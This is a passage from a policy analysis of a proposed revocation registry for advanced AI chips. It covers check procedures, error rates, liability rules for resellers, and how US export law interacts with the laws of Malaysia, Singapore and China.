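Neither check can detect a problem that nobody has reported yet. Suppose thieves take 64 chips from a data centre in Johor on 1 March. A cloud company buys them in good faith on 3 March and installs them on 10 March. The issuer doesn't revoke them until 20 March, so both of the company's checks would find no revocation. Only a later check, or an alert from the registry to the new owner, would reveal the theft.

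Periodic checks would find such cases, but if someone had also exported the chips illegally, General Prohibition 10 would then bar even an honest owner from keeping them without BIS's permission. A law requiring periodic checks should therefore let the owner keep the chips, switched off, while BIS decides what to do.

Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because a data centre that knows the date can move incriminating equipment. Surprise matters less when looking up a chip's status, since the operator cannot change the issuer's record. But an operator could leave chips off the list it submits, so an outside inspector should choose which chips to test.

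The law would also have to specify who may query the registry. If anyone could look up any serial number, a small buyer could check a chip without registering or asking permission, but a smuggler could also find out which chips the authorities had noticed. One compromise is to require a signed reply from the chip with each query, so that only someone with access to the chip could check its status. Chips in servers still in boxes couldn't send a reply, so registered dealers could instead look up their serial numbers through an account that recorded the searches.

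In either case, the buyer needs only the chip's status. The registry could keep the names and addresses of past owners confidential and release them to investigators when needed.

### What the answer should be

NVIDIA's certificate service already returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A legal duty would need more detail, because buyers should be able to tell from each status what to do next.

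| Answer | Meaning | What the buyer could be required to do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The registry lists the chip and nobody has revoked it | Go ahead, unless there are other red flags |
| Revoked | The issuer has withdrawn recognition of the chip, for a stated reason | Stop the sale and ask for a review |
| Under investigation | Someone has reported a problem that the registry has not confirmed | Wait for a fixed period |
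| No record | The registry has never listed the chip | Ask for export papers and proof of purchase |
| No answer | The registry is offline or the connection has failed | Try again later |

A "revoked" answer should state the reason, because only a revocation for diversion suggests that someone has broken export law.

"Under investigation" is the hardest answer to use fairly. It could prevent a stolen chip from being sold while investigators work, but it could also warn the thief. If an investigation had no deadline, an unproven accusation might prevent an owner from selling for months. A limit of perhaps 30 days, with an extension only for good reason, would reduce this harm.

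Checks would often return "no record" at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, partly because so few factories can make advanced chips, but a registry that began with new chips would miss those already in use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could secretly combine new, tracked chips with older, unregistered ones. The government could set a period for owners to register old chips, after which a missing record would be much more suspicious. Smugglers might use this period to register stolen chips as their own, so owners would need to show where they got their chips.

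### How many alarms would be false?

In a hypothetical market of 10,000 used chips, issuers have revoked 200. A check catches 90% of the revoked chips and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked chips | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good chips | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

About 65% of the flags are right (180 of 278). The rest are false alarms, even though the check wrongly flags only 1% of good chips, because good chips outnumber revoked ones 49 to 1.

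The signatures in a cryptographic check would rarely fail by accident, but the check could still have an error rate of 1% because it relies on people to keep the record accurate. An owner might report the wrong server as missing, a repair firm might swap a chip without telling the registry, or an issuer might revoke the wrong batch.

If the law made every flag block a sale automatically and permanently, the owners of 98 good chips could not sell lawful property worth $2.9 million, at $30,000 a chip. The law should instead require the buyer to pause the sale while someone reviews the flag using separate evidence, such as shipping records. A buyer who ignored the flag would risk penalties even under current US law, because a 65% chance of a violation would almost certainly count as a "high probability" if the flag was for diversion.

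The result depends heavily on how common revoked chips are. If issuers had revoked only 20 of the 10,000, the same check would produce 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 15% of alarms would be correct. Automatic refusal would then do far more harm to honest owners than to smugglers.

Clean results can also mislead if many diverted chips have not been revoked. In the original example, only 20 of the 9,722 chips with clean results are revoked, or about 0.2%. But if issuers had found and revoked only a quarter of the diverted chips, there would be 800 diverted chips in total. About 6% of the chips with clean results would then be diverted, not much less than the 8% of all chips before the check.

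### Proving that a check took place

The registry could send the buyer a receipt as proof of the check, since a screenshot showing that a chip hasn't been revoked is easy to fake. The receipt would show the chip's identity, whether it had been revoked, the time of the check and a reference number for the sale. The registry would sign the receipt with its own key so that any later change could be detected. A data centre operator buying 10,000 chips could get one receipt for the whole list.

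The receipt also has to match the chip the buyer receives. A dealer could test a good chip and deliver a revoked one, a swap similar to the replicas in the Super Micro case. A second test at installation would expose the swap if the buyer compared the identities on the two receipts.

Receipts should also expire, and the 24 hours in NVIDIA's worked example would be a reasonable limit for a sale. The law would need to set a cutoff, such as the time of delivery, after which a new revocation would not count against the seller.

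Receipts would also make the duty cheaper to enforce. If the registry recorded 500 sales by a dealer but only 300 checks, BIS could ask the dealer about the other 200 without first finding a smuggled chip. The figures would measure dealers' compliance, which India's phone-recovery statistics cannot do.

### Three liability rules

The law could hold a reseller liable only when it knew a chip had been revoked, or whenever it sold a chip without checking. It could also add a safe harbour, which protects a reseller that made the required check in good faith. The table shows what would happen to a reseller that sold a revoked chip.

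| Rule | It did not check and suspected nothing | It checked and got a wrong clean result | It saw the revocation and sold anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only with knowledge | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Liability for any unchecked sale | Liable | Has met the duty, but other liability may remain | Liable |
| Liability for any unchecked sale, with a safe harbour | Liable | Protected | Liable |

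Take a hypothetical reseller that sells used chips for $30,000 each. Issuers have revoked 2% of the chips it handles, the authorities catch 5% of the sales of revoked chips, and the penalty is $60,000. If the reseller is liable without fault, its expected liability for each unchecked chip is:

0.02 × 0.05 × $60,000 = $60

A $10 check that prevents most of this liability is worth making. The penalty in this example is well below the current civil maximum, so the government could increase it.

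The result is quite sensitive to the share of revoked chips. If issuers had revoked only 0.2% of the chips, the expected liability would be $6, and a reseller thinking only about money would skip a $10 check. When revoked chips are rare, the check therefore needs to be very cheap or the penalty high.

The reseller may also lose profit when a chip fails the check. With the error rates above, the check would flag 278 of every 10,000 chips. If the reseller refused them all and lost $2,000 of profit on each, it would lose about $56 for every chip it checked. Adding the $10 fee brings the total to about $66, slightly more than the $60 of expected liability it was trying to avoid. The reseller could reduce the loss by reviewing the false alarms or buying replacement chips. If 10% of bad sales were caught instead of 5%, the expected liability would double to $120.

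A penalty for skipping the check could work better still, because it would not depend on anyone finding a smuggled chip. If BIS examined the records of 5% of sales and charged $2,000 for each unchecked chip, the expected penalty for skipping the check would be $100 per chip, even if hardly any chips were revoked.

If resellers are liable only when they know a chip has been revoked, a reseller with no suspicions is better off skipping the $10 check, because it can only create liability. The law could remove this advantage by treating resellers who avoid checking as if they knew the chip's status, even when nothing about the deal seemed suspicious. For example, Congress could create a legal presumption that anyone who skipped a required check knew what it would have shown.

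Under that presumption, a reseller that skipped the check on a revoked chip would have to prove it had a good excuse, such as a registry failure, but a reseller that skipped the check on a chip that had not been revoked would face no penalty. This rule is milder than punishing every unchecked sale, but it relies more on investigators finding the revoked chips.

A safe harbour protects resellers from liability for errors they could not have prevented. In the example, the check misses 20 revoked chips in every 10,000. If resellers were liable for those as well, the expected cost would be only $6 per chip. But a small company that sold one server with eight missed chips could owe $480,000. Removing that risk would make the duty much easier to accept.

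If resellers are liable only when they know a chip has been revoked, a safe harbour for those who check would do little, because innocent resellers are not liable anyway. Cautious companies might still want it as protection against an accusation that they deliberately avoided finding out. It would be much more valuable if resellers were also liable for unchecked sales, because checking would then be the only reliable way to avoid a penalty.

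The protection a reseller gets from checking a chip should cover only whether the chip has been revoked. The reseller should still have to obtain any export licence the sale requires and investigate a suspiciously low price or missing papers. Otherwise smugglers would look for chips that nobody had revoked yet, get a clean receipt from the check and use it to reassure buyers.

US export rules already let chip factories rely on certain documents from other companies. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the foundry rule relies on attestations from designers and packaging companies that BIS has vetted. A safe harbour for used chips would similarly let a seller or user rely on a registry's receipt.

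*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it. If a Malaysian operator sold 64 chips to a stranger without reporting the sale, and the chips later turned up in China, the operator would be responsible. This would give each owner a strong reason to record its sales and choose its buyers carefully.

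The rule could be harsh on victims of theft, though an exception for owners who promptly reported their losses would help. Shell companies are a bigger problem. A smuggler could register the chips to a company with no assets, which would then be the latest holder but could not pay. The company that sold the chips to the shell would escape liability unless the law also required sellers to check their buyers.

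### Objections to a registry

The privacy objection is strongest if the registry covers ordinary computers, because it would then record what equipment private individuals own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting tracking to chips, or quantities of chips, where individuals have less at stake. That is practical because very few chips are state-of-the-art AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an estimate of fewer than one in 400,000.

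The CAIS Action Fund adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature. This is less reassuring for a registry, because operators collect those readings for their own use, while a registry might give the government a list of owners. Buyers' access to registry data is easier to limit, because a status check does not need to reveal where a chip is or who owns it.

Companies may worry more about trade secrets. Rivals can estimate how large an AI model a company can train from the number of chips it owns. Fears about trade secrets have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres. The registry could also store ownership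 records separately from the status list. This would reduce the risk of spying but not remove it, because a central list of who owns the world's AI chips would still be a very attractive target.

For small resellers, the look-up fee is the smallest cost. At $10 a chip, a dealer selling 200 chips a year would pay $2,000. It could also expect about two false alarms a year, each of which might delay the sale of a $30,000 chip for weeks. Testing is harder, because a small dealer may not have the power supply or cooling to run an eight-chip server. Independent testers could do the work for several dealers, but BIS would have to accredit them, and Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for doing so exists yet.

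Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips would require vast infrastructure and intensive verification. A status check is simpler because the dealer doesn't have to find out where a chip has been. But the article also argues that location alone would not reveal whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and a "valid" status would not reveal this either.

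Exempting small sales would lower costs but leave a serious gap. CNAS told BIS in its comments that some advanced models for specific tasks, such as generating computer code, need only tens to hundreds of controlled chips. A smuggler could buy that many in a few small batches. Free look-ups and subsidised testing would be a safer way to lower costs than an exemption.

The registry could also be abused, for example by a chip designer with a grudge against a customer or a rival that files a false theft report to delay a sale. To make this harder, the law could require a stated reason for each revocation, notice to the owner and a quick appeal to someone independent of the issuer. CSET recommends a certified third party for location servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and this would suit a status registry too. Whoever caused a wrongful revocation should have to compensate the owner, which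 would discourage careless reports.

Foreign companies may fear abuse by the US government more than abuse by NVIDIA. According to a page from Fudan University in Shanghai, US rules bring companies' server deployments within the "traceable reach" of American regulators, and a company whose equipment is moved from its approved location or put to an unapproved use could lose its exemption from licensing and face liability under General Prohibition 10. Cheng expects allied governments to raise similar concerns about American surveillance if the US government demands reports on sales between foreign companies.

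An independent operator and a fair appeals process would answer only part of this objection, because the United States could still change the grounds for revocation. Critics can also cite published proposals as evidence that a registry might acquire new purposes. Convergence Analysis says that chip registration could lay the groundwork for limits on how much computing power an organisation may have, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a registry to help halt AI training worldwide. A law that listed the permitted grounds for revocation, and required new legislation to add to them, would protect owners better than a promise from the agency running the registry.

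## Can a duty to check bind sellers and users outside the United States?

In principle, a duty to check can bind sellers and users outside the United States. The United States already applies its export rules to foreign companies that resell advanced AI chips, even when the seller and the buyer are in the same foreign country, so it could add a duty to check whether a chip has been revoked. Getting a foreign company to comply is harder, and depends mostly on whether the company needs American technology and whether its own government will help.

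Malaysia and Singapore have acted against suspected chip smuggling, but neither appears to require anyone to check individual chips. In China, a company that rejects a chip because the US government objects to its history could be breaking the law.

### How US law follows the goods

Avellar and Grunewald quote a US government phrase for the American position: "the law follows the goods". ECRA lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers by foreigners as well as Americans. What matters is whether the item is "subject to the EAR", which can happen in several ways:

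- An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes.
- A foreign-made product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.
- Under the "foreign direct product" rule, an item made abroad is covered if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them.

The foreign direct product rule matters especially for AI chips because TSMC makes NVIDIA's H100s in Taiwan, and a chip can travel from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on data centres kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips. Companies also cannot use the exemption for small amounts of American content if they know the chips will go to a data centre that needs a licence to serve Chinese customers.

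If a dealer in Johor sells eight H100s to another dealer across town, US law can treat the sale as an in-country transfer, even though neither is American. The dealers must also follow up red flags. BIS's May 2025 warning against self-blinding covers "reexporters, and transferors" as well as exporters, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025).

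A duty to check before a sale would fit this system fairly easily. Periodic checks would fit less well, because an owner who keeps running a chip is not exporting or transferring it. BIS could make periodic checks a condition of a licence. It could also copy the November rule, which treats certain changes in how a data centre uses its chips as transfers.

Other governments do not have to accept the American claim. International law normally lets a state regulate people on its territory and its own citizens and companies abroad, and a Malaysian dealer selling a Taiwanese-made chip is in neither group. The United States usually answers that foreign companies accept its conditions when they choose to use American technology.

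Foreign courts may not accept that a US duty to check binds sellers in their countries. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and a Dutch court ordered one of them to deliver anyway. That dispute concerned who owned the supplier, and an H100 has a stronger American connection through its design. Even so, a reseller that cancelled a sale because of a US revocation could lose a breach-of-contract case in its own country.

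### Chinese-owned companies outside China

In 2025 it became unclear whether the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce that system, exporters asked whether the older requirement was still in force. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States.

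Quartz (2026) reports that the question mattered for Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* points out that BIS still has not explained whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, which matters because a Chinese parent triggers the license requirement. A joint venture owned equally by a Malaysian company and a Chinese one would be a difficult case.

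"Until further notice", the guidance does not itself require "bona fide" data-centre operators that already have chips and otherwise follow the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS did not define "bona fide" operators or give a timeline.

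A missing licence is an obvious reason to revoke a chip, so NVIDIA might revoke chips that BIS had not told the operator to switch off. A law requiring status checks would have to specify whether the operator could keep running those chips.

### What Washington can do to a foreign company

The same penalties are available against foreign companies as against American ones, but some are much harder to enforce abroad.

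| Measure | What the US government needs | What it depends on abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A violation of the EAR | The company has assets in the United States or wants to keep trading with it |
| Denial of export privileges | Usually a violation or a conviction; a temporary order requires an imminent violation | The company needs items subject to the EAR, and its suppliers obey the order |
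| Entity List | Specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests | The company needs those items and cannot get them through a front company |
| Indictment and extradition | Evidence of a wilful crime | The suspect is in a country that will hand them over, usually for something that is also a crime there |

Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies unilaterally. Collecting the money is difficult, because courts generally do not enforce another country's fines. A small dealer in Johor with no American bank account might ignore a penalty, but a cloud company waiting for its next delivery of NVIDIA chips probably could not.

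The Entity List is the most flexible measure because BIS does not have to prove a violation. BIS could list a reseller that repeatedly ignored a duty to check, even if investigators never found a revoked chip in its warehouse. Listing would be a severe response to a few missed checks, so BIS would probably reserve it for companies it already suspected of smuggling.

Extradition is slow and uncertain. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, in a case connected with US sanctions on Iran. Canada had no matching sanctions, but a Canadian judge let the case continue because the charge was fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. Meng went home in 2021 after reaching a deal with US prosecutors.

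Someone who merely failed to check whether a chip had been revoked would be hard to extradite unless their own country also made that a crime. Someone who falsely told a supplier that they had checked might be easier to extradite, since that could be fraud. The United States generally cannot extradite suspects from China because the two countries have no extradition treaty.

The United States can also put pressure on foreign governments. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. How much pressure the United States applies may depend on its relations with China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the administration issued the rule just as President Trump began a trip to China.

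Malaysia has a lot to lose, with nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) reports that days before the rule came out, bankers were already holding up about half of the financing deals for planned data centres. Once the rule was public, the government said data centres must comply. It planned to notify 117 approved projects when Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

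### Malaysia's permit rule

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). People who know or reasonably suspect that an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

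Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports of US-origin AI chips require a permit, but the legal basis for this seems narrower. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says the ministry used a "catch-all" power over unlisted goods that someone knows or reasonably believes may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. An exporter sending servers to a Chinese online shop could argue that this power does not cover the servers. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that the ministry described the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its list of strategic items. Listing the chips would presumably weaken the exporter's argument.

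The permit concerns a shipment and its likely use. It does not appear to cover a sale between two companies inside Malaysia, or to require anyone to look up a chip's serial number or certificate. Revocation could still matter, because an exporter who knew of it would have more reason to suspect misuse.

Enforcement has become more active since the Megaspeed allegations. In November the ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether the companies' chips had left the country (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). A deputy minister then announced a wider review of AI chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

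Malaysian authorities are a long way from checking AI chips one by one because they do not know which companies have them. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that they did not have proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

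### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore's government has said it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But in April 2025 it warned companies not to use Singapore to evade them, and it has prosecuted people for allegedly lying to server suppliers, which is a crime under Singaporean law.

The main case began in February 2025 with fraud charges against three men. A month later, prosecutors said it involved $390 million of transactions (The Star, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). By July 2026, four companies and four people faced charges (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Three of the companies belong to the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life.

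Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three Aperia executives conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Preliminary investigations suggested that servers from Dell and Super Micro went on to Malaysia and may have contained NVIDIA chips. Police have barred the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

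A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges in mid-November, including one for acquiring the benefits of crime, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the charges concern 917 servers. The allegations remain unproven. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that the first four people had not entered pleas as of July.

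To prove the fraud charges, prosecutors have to show that someone deceived a supplier, but not that a particular chip reached China or that NVIDIA revoked it. A later buyer in Malaysia who made no false statements would not be guilty of this fraud, even if they had not checked the chips.

Singapore's approach could still help enforce a duty to check. If NVIDIA made its resellers certify that they had looked up every used chip, a reseller that lied on the certificate might be committing fraud under Singaporean law. Singapore could then prosecute the reseller without enforcing American export law. This approach would not catch a reseller that openly refused to check, although NVIDIA could stop supplying it.

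### China's ban on helping foreign measures

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips could break US law. Eight days later, China's Ministry of Commerce warned that any organisation or individual that carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 12 of that law forbids implementing discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue for compensation.

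The ministry already had "blocking rules" from January 2021. According to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*, they deal with foreign laws that improperly restrict trade between Chinese parties and third countries. An American rule that stops a Malaysian company from selling a server to a Chinese one is a good example of what China objects to.

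In April 2026 China's State Council, its central government, added two decrees. Decree 834 allows countermeasures against foreigners who disrupt or discriminate against China's supply chains. Decree 835 covers foreign measures that reach improperly beyond the issuing country's borders. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes these as measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the legitimate rights of its citizens and organisations. According to Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm, the State Council's legal department works with other agencies to identify such measures.

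The new tools include orders against enforcing a foreign measure, a "malicious entity list" and civil remedies, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the decrees mostly organise and extend powers that China has developed since 2020. That is probably right about the legal concepts, but the risk of enforcement has increased. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the Commerce Ministry has since issued its first blocking order, against US sanctions.

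Chinese authorities have wide discretion over when to use these powers. They might ignore a company that quietly declines to buy a few revoked chips but act against one that publicly cuts off a major Chinese customer. Beijing would be more likely to object to a formal US duty to check, because every company that refused a deal would then be following an American rule.

### A cloud operator in both countries

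Suppose a cloud company based in Singapore depends on American hardware and has data centres in Johor and Shanghai. BIS writes to tell the company that smugglers diverted 64 of its H100s and that NVIDIA has revoked them. The company bought the chips in good faith.

If the chips are in Johor and the dealer and customers are all Malaysian, the conflict is small. China would have little reason to complain, since no Chinese company loses anything. General Prohibition 10 now applies, so the company should switch the chips off and ask BIS for permission to keep them.

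If a company's revoked chips are in Shanghai, US law still requires it to stop using them. But if it switches them off, a Chinese customer may sue, arguing that the company helped implement a discriminatory foreign measure. The company also can't send BIS its records stored in China without official approval, because China's Data Security Law forbids giving such data to foreign law-enforcement agencies without it.

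Neither government has to excuse the company because of the other's law. Under 15 CFR 734.12, obeying either the EAR or a foreign law does not relieve anyone of duties under the other. The company could ask both governments for permission, but either might refuse or take months to answer.

The company's best option is probably to move the customer's work to other lawful machines straight away. If the contract allows this and the service continues, the customer has much less to sue over. The company could then leave the 64 chips switched off while it asks BIS what it may do with them. Even storing the chips needs BIS's permission, though, and Chinese authorities could still object to the company's reason for moving the work.

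If a company has no spare machines, its decision whether to obey the US government depends largely on where it earns its money. The 64 chips might be worth $2 million, which is small compared with losing all future supplies from NVIDIA. A company that earns 5% of its revenue in China would probably obey, but one that earns 80% there might reasonably refuse.

The reason for the revocation matters too. If NVIDIA had revoked the chips because their secret keys leaked, the company could replace them as a security precaution, without enforcing a foreign trade restriction. A revocation for theft would also be easier to explain to a Chinese court than one for a breach of US export rules.

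The company would probably have faced no conflict without the letter from BIS, because it had no other reason to suspect the chips. A duty to check would make such conflicts more common, since companies would keep discovering facts that one country requires them to act on, even though another may punish them for doing so.

### Would an international status list help?

The best argument for a shared list is that chips can cross borders faster than information about them. Thieves could steal servers in Johor and offer them for sale in Singapore the same afternoon. If both countries used the same list, an honest dealer in Singapore could find the theft report with one search. Malaysia's request for importers' names also suggests that governments in the region want more information than the US government gives them.

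Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators need company records and may need to inspect sites. Investigators would still have to do that work if there were a status list, but the list would give dealers the results. Even a partial list would make stolen chips harder to sell openly in the countries that used it.

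The strongest argument against an international revocation list is that China, where most smuggled chips probably are, is unlikely to enforce a list based on American export law. A mistake would also have wider effects than on a national list, because a wrongly revoked server would become hard to sell in every member country.

Governments would also disagree about what belongs on the list. Theft is a crime everywhere, but selling a server to a Chinese-owned company is an offence mainly because the United States requires a licence. A list limited to theft and proven fraud would attract more members and give China fewer grounds to object. But it would miss many diverted chips, since their owners often sold them willingly and no one involved has been convicted.

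An agreement between countries would have to settle which of them could add a chip to the registry, and how an owner in Malaysia could challenge an entry made in the United States. It would also need the rules on evidence, appeals and compensation that any registry needs. US officials would have to share some information that they now keep confidential. Member countries would need to accept each other's receipts for checks, so that a check in Singapore would protect the buyer from penalties in the United States.

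Existing export-control agreements offer only limited help. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses, makes decisions by consensus and leaves enforcement to each member. China, Malaysia and Singapore are not members. A smaller agreement between the United States, Malaysia and Singapore looks more realistic, since Malaysia says the three are already working together against chip smuggling.

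Each member could then write the duty to check into its own law. A dealer in Johor who skipped a check would face a Malaysian court, and the United States would not need to seek the dealer's extradition or claim authority over a sale between two Malaysian companies.
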